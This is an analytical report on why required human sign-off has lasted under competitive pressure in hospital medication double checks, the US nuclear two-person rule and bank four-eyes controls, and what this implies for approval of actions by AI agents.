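# Required human sign-off that survived competitive pressure, and whether it can last for AI agents

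## What a human checkpoint is and what counts as survival

A human checkpoint is a point at which an action may not go ahead until a named person, other than the one who prepared it, has checked or approved it. Many kinds of work have them. Before a nurse on a children's ward gives certain medicines, a second nurse has to check the dose. Before a bank sends a large payment, someone other than the clerk who entered it has to release it.

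A checkpoint takes up a second person's time on every action, including the great majority in which nothing is wrong. A firm or state that drops one gains an advantage in cost, speed or readiness over rivals that keep it. Competitive pressure means this advantage. Some checkpoints have lasted for decades despite it. Why did they last, and do they still catch anything?

Both questions now bear on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of their own actions, such as running commands or sending payments. A user can choose to approve every action, some of them or none, and each approval the user gives up lets the agent work faster. Delegation creep is the gradual loosening of limits on what an agent may do without a person's approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports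 that releases of agents accelerated sharply in 2025 and that agents became more autonomous over the same period. This shows that the market is moving toward more autonomy, but it is not quite evidence of creep, since a developer can sell a more autonomous product without anyone relaxing an existing limit.

Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, timed double checks as 298 nurses gave 5,140 doses on nine wards of one paediatric hospital. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses. A hospital that dropped the double-checking rule could use those hours for other work.

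### On paper, in practice, in effect

A checkpoint can survive in three degrees. It survives on paper if the rule still stands, in practice if people still carry out the check, and in effect if the check still catches errors or wrongdoing. Reading the rule is enough to establish survival on paper. Establishing survival in practice requires observing the check, because a signature proves only that somebody signed. Establishing survival in effect requires counting the errors that the check stopped, or comparing error rates with and without it.

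The ward study has evidence on all three. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses skipped the check or left it incomplete for only 6.5% of these doses. But for 92.5% of them the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the answer ought to be. Only 36 doses (1.0%) got an independent check.

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between the mandatory check and fewer errors. The odds ratio (the odds of an error with the check divided by the odds without it, so that 1 means no difference) was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. That interval is wide enough to include a real benefit, and with only 36 independent checks in the sample, the study provides almost no evidence about checks done properly. Where the double check was optional, nurses did one for 26.3%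 of doses, and errors were less likely on those doses (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps nurses who choose to ask for a check want the answer, or perhaps they are more careful to begin with; an observational study cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, the degrees do not run in order of benefit, since an optional check may do some good and a required one may do little.

In a systematic review that covers other hospitals, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite observed compliance from roughly 50% to almost 100%, and they warn that a documented check may not have been independent. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free second nurse explain much of the skipping. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise, hospital staff performed a median of one of the double check's seven items.

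There is even less evidence on whether double checking works, though the rule is old and common. Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found thirteen studies of varying quality and concluded that they were insufficient to link double checking with fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreed that good studies were lacking but defended the judicious use of independent double checks. Hardly anybody has measured the effect of these independent checks, and nobody has shown that they fail.

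In organisation theory, Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a policy–practice gap, where an organisation ignores its own rule, from a means–ends gap, where it follows the rule but the rule does not achieve its purpose. They argue that scholars have attended to the first, and that the second has become more common and more consequential. A checkpoint that people still carry out but that no longer achieves its purpose falls into the means–ends gap, and it is easy to overlook because every form still has two signatures.

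### Four forces that could hold a checkpoint in place

For a checkpoint to last, something has to offset competitive pressure, and there are four main candidates. Liability makes whoever skipped the check pay when harm follows. Regulation makes the check a legal duty, which an authority can enforce with fines or the loss of a licence. It also binds rivals, so none of them can gain by lawfully dropping the check. With insurance, the insurer can charge more or refuse to pay if the check is missing. Professional norms are the standards that members of an occupation teach and expect of one another, so someone who skips the check loses standing among colleagues even if nobody sues.

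It is not always obvious what keeps a checkpoint in place. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of children's units in hospitals, describes the second signature as "performative at best". One nurse told the researchers that no law required two nurses to check oral medicines, but that the children's service had refused at once when staff offered to remove the requirement. On that nurse's account, the rule survived because of habit or the organisation's wish for control, and neither gave the nurses much reason to do the check well.

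### How much a second check buys

Suppose 1,000 errors reach a first checker, who misses 10% of them, or 100. If a second checker works independently and also misses 10%, 10 of those 100 get past both, which is 1% of the original errors. If the errors that fool the first checker also tend to fool the second, and the second misses half of them, 50 get through, or 5%. In general, the share that escapes is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the first checker's miss rate and *b* is the second checker's miss rate on the errors the first one missed. If the checkers are independent, *b* is no higher than the second checker's miss rate on other errors.

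Testing the two people separately would not reveal the difference. A second checker who misses 50 of the 100 hard errors and 50 of the other 900 has an overall miss rate of 10%, the same as the independent colleague, but lets five times as many errors through. To find *b*, an organisation has to plant errors or trace the ones that got past both people.

Each added checker also catches far fewer errors than the one before. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that if one checker catches 70% of errors, two such checkers working independently catch 91%, and three catch 97.3%. If one action in a hundred contains an error, the 1,000 errors above lie among 100,000 actions, and the second checker still has to review all 100,000 to find at most the 100 errors that remain. A manager under competitive pressure sees the hours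 spent on review every week but sees caught errors only occasionally.

### Why checkers fail together

Two checkers can miss the same error because it is hard for anyone to catch, as when two drugs have nearly the same name. They can also miss it because they share information. A second nurse who hears the expected dose before working it out is more likely to repeat the first nurse's mistake, so the check is weaker than it appears in the records.

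Trust in the first check can also weaken the second. Cymek tested this with volunteers who searched images for a rare target, the letter E, in a task modelled on reading mammograms. In one experiment, the second inspector in each pair could not see the first one's work. Effort did not drop, and pairs found 6.38 of nine targets per block of images, compared with 3.58 for people working alone. In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made, but the marks were scripted and almost always right. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. In the last block, the script left all nine targets unmarked, and the second inspectors found an average of 3.05.

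That may not be complacency, because solo inspectors found only 3.21 in the same block and spent 7.6 seconds an image, and neither difference was significant. Pairs still found 6.06. So seeing a colleague's marks changed how people worked, but the second look still helped, at least over one session with students and other young adults. The older studies Cymek reviews are less encouraging. In one, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. In another, two people monitoring an automated chemical plant together cross-checked no more of its decisions than one person did alone.

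When the first checker is a machine, the tendency to defer to it at the expense of other evidence is called automation bias. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on experiments from the 1990s, Skitka separates two forms: omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Eighty students flew a simple desktop simulation, some with an automated aid that announced events and some with only their gauges and map. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and those without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid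 did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight two-person crews made as many omission and commission errors as 48 people working alone. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, but second checkers in real workplaces usually have other work too. Telling participants that they must verify each instruction did not help either. Teaching them about automation bias cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

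The strength of automation bias with present-day AI depends heavily on the setting. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The product did not exist, and the first ten ratings were all correct in order to build trust, so these figures show how radiologists responded to supposed AI advice, not how often they make errors in clinics. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports low rates of automation bias, 3.9% among cadets at the United States Military Academy and 9.0% among members of the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. An overseer who distrusts the machine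 creates a different problem for a checkpoint, because every needless refusal adds to the pressure to remove it.

The effort needed to correct an AI system seems to matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. On many approval screens, accepting takes one click while refusing requires an investigation. Having many requests to review makes the problem worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, the loss of attention that occurs when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions.

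### The selection problem

Finding what lasting checkpoints have in common isn't enough to show why they lasted. As the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) explains in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, studying only cases with the outcome of interest shows what those cases share, but not whether cases without the outcome lack that feature.

Geddes's main example concerns economic growth. Scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all kept labour under tight control, and inferred that this control helped growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with growth per head from 1960 to 1982. In this wider set the relationship disappeared, with repression accounting for about 7% of the variation in growth and the slope slightly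 negative. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, since other factors might be hiding a real effect, but the fast-growing cases alone had never been evidence for it.

Her second example is closer to the subject of this report. The link looked strong among East Asian countries alone because the region happened to contain several countries with both traits, so choosing cases by region also meant choosing them by outcome. Anyone who picks checkpoints from nuclear weapons, banking, pharmacy and aviation runs a similar risk. States regulate all four closely, so nearly every surviving checkpoint on such a list will be backed by regulation, whether or not regulation helped it survive.

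The remedy is to include cases where a human check was removed, especially in the same industries. If a regulated industry dropped one, as airlines did with the flight engineer, then regulation alone is not enough to preserve it, and the useful question is what the regulator would accept in its place. A few such cases can disprove a sweeping claim, but they cannot show how often checkpoints survive. The record also favors survivors, because rules still in force are easy to find and a check that a firm quietly dropped may have left no trace. How a case is classified also depends on how fully the check survives. The double check on the children's ward survives on paper and, loosely, in practice, but judged by its effect it may belong among the removals.

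## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

Under the two-person rule, the United States Air Force forbids anyone to work alone on a nuclear weapon. The rule is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component, according to the 2013 instruction quoted by the historian Wellerstein (2018) in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine *Nuclear Operations* (2020) requires both people to have passed a screening programme for reliability, know the task and its safety requirements, and be able to spot a wrong act promptly.

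The two people work side by side, so the second lacks the independence that helps a double check catch honest mistakes. That matters less for preventing sabotage or theft, because either would require an accomplice, and the screening is partly meant to make accomplices hard to find.

The instruction lets people break the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to their safety or to the security of a weapon, but an exercise of the war plan does not count as an emergency. Air Force doctrine lets commanders deviate from a safety rule in an emergency, but even then they may not use a weapon until they have an authentic order.

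### How a Minuteman launch works

The Minuteman is a land-based intercontinental missile that the Air Force first deployed in 1962. Two officers in an underground control centre monitor a group of missiles in distant silos. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the launch sequence at one centre, Delta One, which controlled ten missiles.

When an alarm sounded and a coded message came over the speakers, the two launch officers checked that the message was authentic. They then opened a small red safe, which had a separate lock for each officer, and took out two launch keys. After they put the keys into their consoles, the commander read out the characters of the code, the deputy repeated them, and they turned their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The missiles still stayed in their silos until a second "vote" arrived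 from another control centre or an airborne command post. For the Minuteman II, the whole sequence took under five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

The present Minuteman III works similarly. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the missile wing in Wyoming, Wiese explains that a crew first enables the missile with a code. The crew then turns its keys to send a launch vote, and a launch requires votes from two crews. Several control centres together can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch. An officer can refuse to turn a key, but that may not prevent a launch.

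The check on the Soviet submarine B-59 was stronger because its officers judged whether to fire at all, while a Minuteman crew judges only whether the order is genuine. According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, the submarine's captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo on 27 October 1962, when American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges nearby. He needed the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

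### Origins and the argument over readiness

The American rule dates from the late 1950s, although its exact starting date is hard to establish. In October 1958 Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, wrote a memorandum on accidental and unauthorised detonation. Wellerstein's (2018) entry *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"* focuses on the memorandum's proposals for locks and for sensors that would keep a weapon from firing in the wrong conditions. In a recollection that Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces, Iklé wrote that before 1957 a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon without safety locks, and that his study also called for two people always to be in charge of critical controls. He added that General Curtis LeMay had every recommendation carried out.

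LeMay may well have done so for the two-person rule, but he cannot have done so for the coded locks, which the armed services kept resisting for years. The wider body of safety rules also took time. President Kennedy approved the procedures for drawing them up only in November 1963, in a memorandum that Rizzuto (2018) catalogues.

The United States was competing with the Soviet Union on readiness, because a weapon that could not be fired in time might not deter anyone. Air Force doctrine uses the term "usability paradox" for the problem that weapons must be usable enough to convince an enemy, yet not so usable that one person or one fault could set them off. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, reviewed Eric Schlosser's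 history of nuclear accidents and agreed with its finding that the perceived need for readily usable weapons had generally overridden concern for their safety (Blair, 2014).

Requiring a second officer reduces readiness only slightly, since both officers are already at their consoles when the order comes, but a coded lock can prevent a launch if the code never arrives. If Iklé's account is right, that difference probably explains why commanders accepted the two-person rule so much sooner than the locks.

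### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. One early version had a four-digit code, and two custodians each knew only two of the digits, so the two-person rule was built into the device.

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* records Kennedy's decision on 6 June 1962 to buy permissive links for all the weapons dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. *Nuclear Command and Control* puts the number of weapons at about 7,000 and quotes a report on how loosely the United States controlled some of them. At an airfield in Germany, inspectors found an aircraft loaded with live nuclear weapons and ready for take-off, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Asked what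 he would do if the pilot took off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist among the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

Historians of the locks disagree about whom they were meant to stop. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that the threat was physical capture by an unstable ally or an advancing Soviet army, not American launch officers. The textbook says the government told Congress that the locks protected against foreigners, but privately worried more about American officers acting on their own. The textbook also presents Kennedy's memorandum as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, which began four months after he signed it, so its account of motives calls for some caution. Still, Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in American hands too.

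According to Bellovin, the Pentagon saw a benefit in the locks. Generals wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where an invading army might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. With locks, they could put the weapons there and keep control of them. In this setting, a single device improved both safety and readiness, contrary to what the Joint Chiefs had argued.

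Britain, by contrast, lets its submarine officers fire without codes from home if they agree among themselves. It feared that a submarine dependent on such codes could not retaliate once the country's leaders were dead. The officers keep the arming material in safes on board, with a letter from the prime minister.

### The dispute over the zero code

The decision on locks came more slowly for Minuteman. *Permissive link for Minuteman*, by Rizzuto, summarises a Defense Department memorandum of August 1963 that put off the decision until a feasibility report was ready. The lock that crews eventually had was part of the launch system, not the warhead. Bellovin faults Blair for confusing the two, though he was not surprised by what Blair reported about the code.

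In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounts asking Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, what he had believed about the Minuteman locks at the time. Blair (2015) claims, with references, that until 1977 the unlocking panel in each control centre had to read 00000000, that every crew knew this, and that the launch checklist required them to make sure of it. The Air Force told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, the Air Force added that a launch needs codes that are not stored in the control centres.

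Blair's evidence comes from Air Force documents. The 1973 technical manual says the code switches are set to 00000000 under normal conditions, and its launch checklist tells a crew member to turn the enabling switch, with no step for entering a code. The 1978 manual adds that step. The official history of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, describes a plan from between those years to remove the unlock code from the control centres, which suggests that a code was in place there by then.

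Blair was a party to the dispute, but he cites the manuals by number and page, and on this evidence he is right that before 1977 a crew needed no code from outside to unlock its missiles. The Air Force's denial might be literally true if the Air Force did not count a row of zeros as a code, but its description of codes held elsewhere fits only the later period. The two-person rule still applied when the code was all zeros, because a launch required both officers, but there was no technical barrier against officers who conspired.

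### Sleeping crews and other violations

SAC introduced real launch codes more to save money than to guard against rogue officers. It wanted fewer missile crews, and its Rivet Save programme cut the number of crew members by a third, according to Nuclear Companion. Crews now served 24-hour alerts during which one of the two officers could sleep. Blair writes that crews had always slept on duty, in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had tolerated it. To allow it officially, SAC needed another way to stop the officer who was awake from launching without authorisation, so it installed panels that unlocked the missiles only with a code sent as part of the launch order.

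SAC thus replaced part of a human check with a lock to save on staff. The trade may have been reasonable, since a second officer can stop one conspirator, but a code that comes from outside can also stop two. But SAC had gone without this safeguard for fifteen years, and installed it only as part of a plan to cut costs.

Other checks failed without anyone planning it. In 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto an aircraft by mistake, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five checks that should have caught the error:

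- Handlers in the storage area worked from an out-of-date schedule.
- The ground crew did not wait for that inspection to finish before moving the missiles.
- Nobody looked through the glass portholes that would have shown whether the warheads were real.
- The driver called in the identification numbers, but the control centre did not check them.
- The navigator did not inspect the wing that carried the live missiles.

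The warheads were missing for 36 hours. The five checks did not fail independently, because the airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist.

Blair also points to nearly 1,500 incidents that Air Force units reported between 2009 and 2013. Some were deliberate violations of safety rules, but the total includes broken equipment, so it is a poor measure of how often people ignored the two-person rule. A 2014 cheating scandal is more directly relevant, because an officer who does not know the procedure cannot be relied on to notice when a colleague departs from it. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that investigators found 34 officers cheating on their monthly certification exams and that 92 missile officers lost their certification.

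### What held the rule in place

These were all failures of procedure. None involved one person turning both keys, because the switches are too far apart for that, even when the crew is tired or careless. Physical enforcement best explains why the launch rule survived in practice, since the same organisation let officers sleep through their watch and skip inspections.

Liability and insurance, two of the four forces that could hold a checkpoint in place, did little to preserve the two-person rule because the state owns the weapons and would bear the loss itself. Regulation mattered, but the Air Force writes its own instruction, and the pressure to strengthen controls came from the president and Congress. Professional norms were too weak to ensure that both officers stayed awake.

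Having a single owner helped, because no rival firm could win the Air Force's business by offering to staff a control centre with one officer. The Air Force still faced pressure to save money, as Rivet Save shows. The stakes probably limited how far that pressure could go, since SAC was willing to let one officer sleep only if a new lock was in place.

It is harder to say whether the rule is still effective. The United States has never had an unauthorised nuclear launch, but nobody can tell how many attempts the rule deterred, if any.

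### No second approval for the president

The two-person rule applies to everyone who handles the weapons but not to the president, who orders their use. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that, contrary to common belief, the secretary of defence does not have to agree. A president may consult others, but none has a formal veto. In the procedure War on the Rocks describes, the president reads a response from a coded card to a duty officer at the Pentagon. A match proves who is giving the order, but nobody checks whether the order is sound.

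The requirement for presidential authorization of nuclear strikes began as a restraint on the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army's chief of staff ruled that no further atomic bomb could be dropped on Japan without President Truman's express authority. Truman wanted to keep the decision away from the military, and a National Security Council paper made presidential control formal policy in 1948. The policy was set by directives and was never written into statute.

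Defenders of sole authority appeal to the Constitution. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) cites the president's role as commander in chief and Alexander Hamilton's argument that the direction of war calls for "a single hand". According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, the constitutional argument appeared only after the policy was in place, which weakens the argument as a historical explanation but does not refute it. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wanted major changes to restrain a president who would start a nuclear war without apparent cause and to keep presidents from being rushed into retaliation.

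The practical objection to requiring a second approver is that it could delay a launch, when a missile can cross the world in half an hour. This objection is strong when an attack is already under way, but much weaker when the president is considering striking first.

### Promises to keep a human in control

Governments have recently begun to promise that a human, not an AI system, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step but say much work remains. They add that putting AI into nuclear operations is not currently a priority for the Pentagon, so the promise has not yet required it to give up much. The promise is also weaker than the two-person rule, because one human is enough to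 meet it.

India told a United Nations debate in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pravda.Ru, a Russian outlet to treat with caution, reports in *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 General Assembly resolution calling for exclusive human control. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, the same article describes Russia, China and the United States as discussing a human-control agreement around the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen.

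The summit's declaration was more modest. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that it promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but included no timetable or arms-control commitments. The summary in Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* mentions no pledge on human control either.

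Some strategists see an advantage in removing the human. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand so it could strike back even if its leaders were dead, and *Armageddon on Autopilot*, by Schwartz and Horowitz, cites two American analysts who want a version for the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They gave British members of parliament and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike on any NATO country that comes to its aid. Participants found the threat more credible, and were more likely to back down, when an automated system would carry it out.

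## Four-eyes control in banks

Unlike the Air Force, banks have rivals, and a bank that handles payments and loans with fewer people can charge less or keep more profit. Yet banks have a second person approve many payments and risky loans. Bankers call this four-eyes control, or maker-checker, because one person prepares a transaction and another releases it.

### One payment and one loan

*Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024) describes how Citi's business customers can require a second person to approve a payment. To pay a supplier through the bank's website, a clerk, the maker, enters the supplier's account number and the amount. The bank's system holds the payment and sends it to colleagues the company has named as checkers. One of them reviews it on a separate device and releases it. A criminal who has stolen the clerk's password cannot move the money without a checker, and the checker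 may also notice a mistyped amount. The customer chooses whether to switch the control on and which kinds and sizes of payment need it.

In Germany, the sales department that finds a borrower votes on the loan application, and so does a back office that does not sell loans. *MaRisk* (2026), the risk management rules of the German financial supervisor BaFin, requires both to vote in favour if the loan is risky enough. The departments must remain separate up to the management board, so that the head of sales cannot give orders to the person who votes on risk. If a committee decides, its voting rules must prevent the sales side from outvoting the back office.

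When the two votes differ, the bank has to refuse the loan or refer it to a higher level, which can still approve it. A director may also, within limits, decide alone and go against the votes, but the bank must then highlight the decision in its risk report. So the back office can delay a loan and make an override visible, but it cannot always block the loan.

BaFin expects the back office to do at least a plausibility check, but not to repeat the sales department's analysis. An employee with access to all the important documents checks whether the case for the loan is convincing and whether the loan's size and form are defensible. This resembles the primed check on the children's ward, where the second nurse already knew what the answer ought to be. But unlike the two nurses, who wanted the same thing, the back office does not share the sales department's interest in making the sale.

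The German rule has lasted for more than twenty years. A 2002 BaFin circular, reproduced by RegAlert, already required banks to separate front and back offices in lending.

### Three rules under one name

People use "four-eyes principle" for several different rules. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) quotes a 1997 explanation by the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors: "segregation of various functions, crosschecking, dual control of assets, double signatures". The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* (2018) uses almost the same words to require banks to have all these kinds of controls.

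European Union law also applies the four-eyes principle to a bank's leadership. Under Article 13 of the Capital Requirements Directive, authorities may license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business. This makes it harder for one person to run a bank unchallenged, but it does not require the directors to sign off together on any particular payment or loan.

Separation of duties divides a transaction among several people, so that the person who makes a deal does not also settle and record it. The settlement clerk may be unable to refuse the deal, but sees whether the trader's account of it matches the money that moves. Under dual approval, by contrast, the transaction cannot go ahead until another person releases it.

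A bank needs both separation of duties and required approval. If a trader can alter the records, an approver may be looking at false figures. If nobody has to approve a payment, staff may discover a mistake only after the money has gone, even when duties are separate.

### Barings: one man in charge of trading and settlement

Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762, sent Nick Leeson to Singapore in 1992 to run its futures business there. He headed both the traders and the back office that settled and recorded their trades. He was betting on the direction of Japanese markets and hiding his losses in an error account numbered 88888, while his managers thought he was making low-risk profits from small price differences between exchanges. Banks use error accounts to hold small mistakes until someone corrects them. The clerks who might have questioned this one worked for Leeson, and he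 kept it out of most of the reports to London.

In 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson could start transactions and then have them settled and recorded on his own instructions. They recommended that he give up control of the back office, but management had still not made him do so when the bank collapsed in February 1995. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision put the losses at £827 million, and the Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1. Losses had stood at £208 million at the end of 1994, so about three quarters of the damage came in the last two months.

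Barings shows what can happen without separation of duties, but it doesn't show how well separation works. Leeson's reported profits probably gave his managers a reason to leave him in charge of both trading and settlement. An independent settlement clerk would have needed no special skill to ask why an error account was so large.

### Revlon: three people with the same wrong belief

In August 2020, Citibank made a mistaken payment even though people had carried out a check on it. The bank was handling loan payments for Revlon, a cosmetics company, and meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it sent them about $900 million, mostly its own money, which paid off loans not due for another three years.

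The interest payment was part of a wider restructuring of Revlon's debt. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that Citibank used a program called Flexcube to calculate the interest and route it to each lender. To process the transaction, staff had to enter it as though Revlon were repaying the loans in full, then divert the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank.

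According to the trial court's opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, the maker had to fill in three fields to divert the principal but filled in only one. The maker and the checker worked for a contractor in India, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three thought that one field was enough. Flexcube warned that money was about to leave the bank, but they expected money to leave because the interest was supposed to be paid out.

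The three misunderstood the software in the same way, so the second and third reviews were unlikely to catch the maker's mistake. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Catching the error required someone who knew the software better or who checked something else, such as the total about to leave the bank.

Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Lenders who had received about $500 million refused. The trial court ruled for them in February 2021, reasoning that the transfers matched the debt to the penny and that apparently no bank had ever made a mistake of this size or kind. An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. Law360's case page *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) records that Citibank had settled with all ten lenders by December 2022.

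### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error, according to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment. The bank reversed the payment several hours later.

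The checker reviewed an entry that a colleague had made, while the third employee caught the error by looking at balances that no longer made sense. Checking the balances is more independent than taking a second look at the same screen, but it happens later. That delay matters a great deal when the money has gone to somebody else, though little when both accounts belong to the same bank.

The error was less dangerous than it sounds. Citigroup told reporters that the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts and that the bank could not have executed a payment that large (Shibu, 2025, *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*). Experts cited in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) called mistakes this large extremely rare.

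Smaller errors are more common. Shibu reports that Citigroup had thirteen near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and ten in 2024, in which the bank processed a wrong amount but recovered the funds. These figures count only errors that got past the checkers. Nobody has published the number that the checkers stopped, so their miss rate could be very low or very high.

### Evidence from mortgages

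The evidence on loans is better because a bank can later see who repaid. In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at one large European bank between 2008 and 2011 and found that requiring a risk manager's approval cut default rates by more than half. Loan officers could approve safer-looking applications alone but had to send riskier ones to a risk manager. The cutoff depended on the applicant's credit rating and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the home's value).

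In the working-paper version, Berg (2014) reports that 3.18% of the loans that went to risk managers defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the others. This comparison hides the effect of the risk managers' involvement because they handled riskier borrowers. Berg therefore compared loans close to the cutoff for involving a risk manager, a method known as regression discontinuity. Among borrowers with ratings of 3 or 4 in the early period, the default rate was 5.26% just below a loan-to-value ratio of 100%, where no risk manager was involved. Above 100%, where the bank required approval, it was 1.77%, although these borrowers owed more than their homes were worth.

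In May 2009 the bank tightened its rules and sent more kinds of application to risk managers. Defaults fell sharply in the affected groups but not in the others. Loan officers might have adjusted the figures to keep an application below the threshold for review, so Berg also classified applications by the figures officers first entered and found similar results.

Risk managers worked in a single city and did not speak to applicants, so they had no better information than the loan officers. But their incentives were different. Loan officers earned more when they made more loans, while risk managers received a fixed salary and the bank blamed them if too many loans went bad.

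Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they saw. For rejections alone to have halved the default rate, the rejected fifth would have had to default at six times the rate of the approved loans. Risk managers may have been that good at spotting bad loans, but loan officers may also have stopped submitting applications they could not defend. Berg (2014), in slides for a talk in Chicago, favours the second explanation. He compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. The devil's advocate rarely blocked anyone, because his presence discouraged weak nominations.

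If that is right, a checkpoint can be useful even if it rejects few requests. But a low rejection rate makes the checkpoint easy to cut, because managers see a department that approves four out of five requests and don't see the applications that nobody sent. A lower default rate also doesn't prove that the bank made more money, since the bank loses interest from rejected applicants who might have repaid their loans.

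### Evidence from small-business ratings

Brown and colleagues found much less benefit from four-eyes control in lending to small firms. They studied 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks proposed between 2006 and 2013. All six banks used the same model, which combined a firm's accounts with the loan officer's answers to seven questions about its management and prospects. The model produced a rating from 1 to 8, with 8 the safest, and the loan officer could override it. For 77% of the ratings, a credit officer had to approve the result and could change it.

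Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew someone would check them. After adjusting for differences between clients and officers, Brown and colleagues estimated the increase at about 0.2 of a notch, equivalent to one rating in five being a full notch too high. Credit officers expected this and reversed about one in eight of the one-notch upgrades. They mainly caught open overrides, for which loan officers had to file a reason. Experienced loan officers relied more on generous answers to the seven questions, which credit officers rarely corrected.

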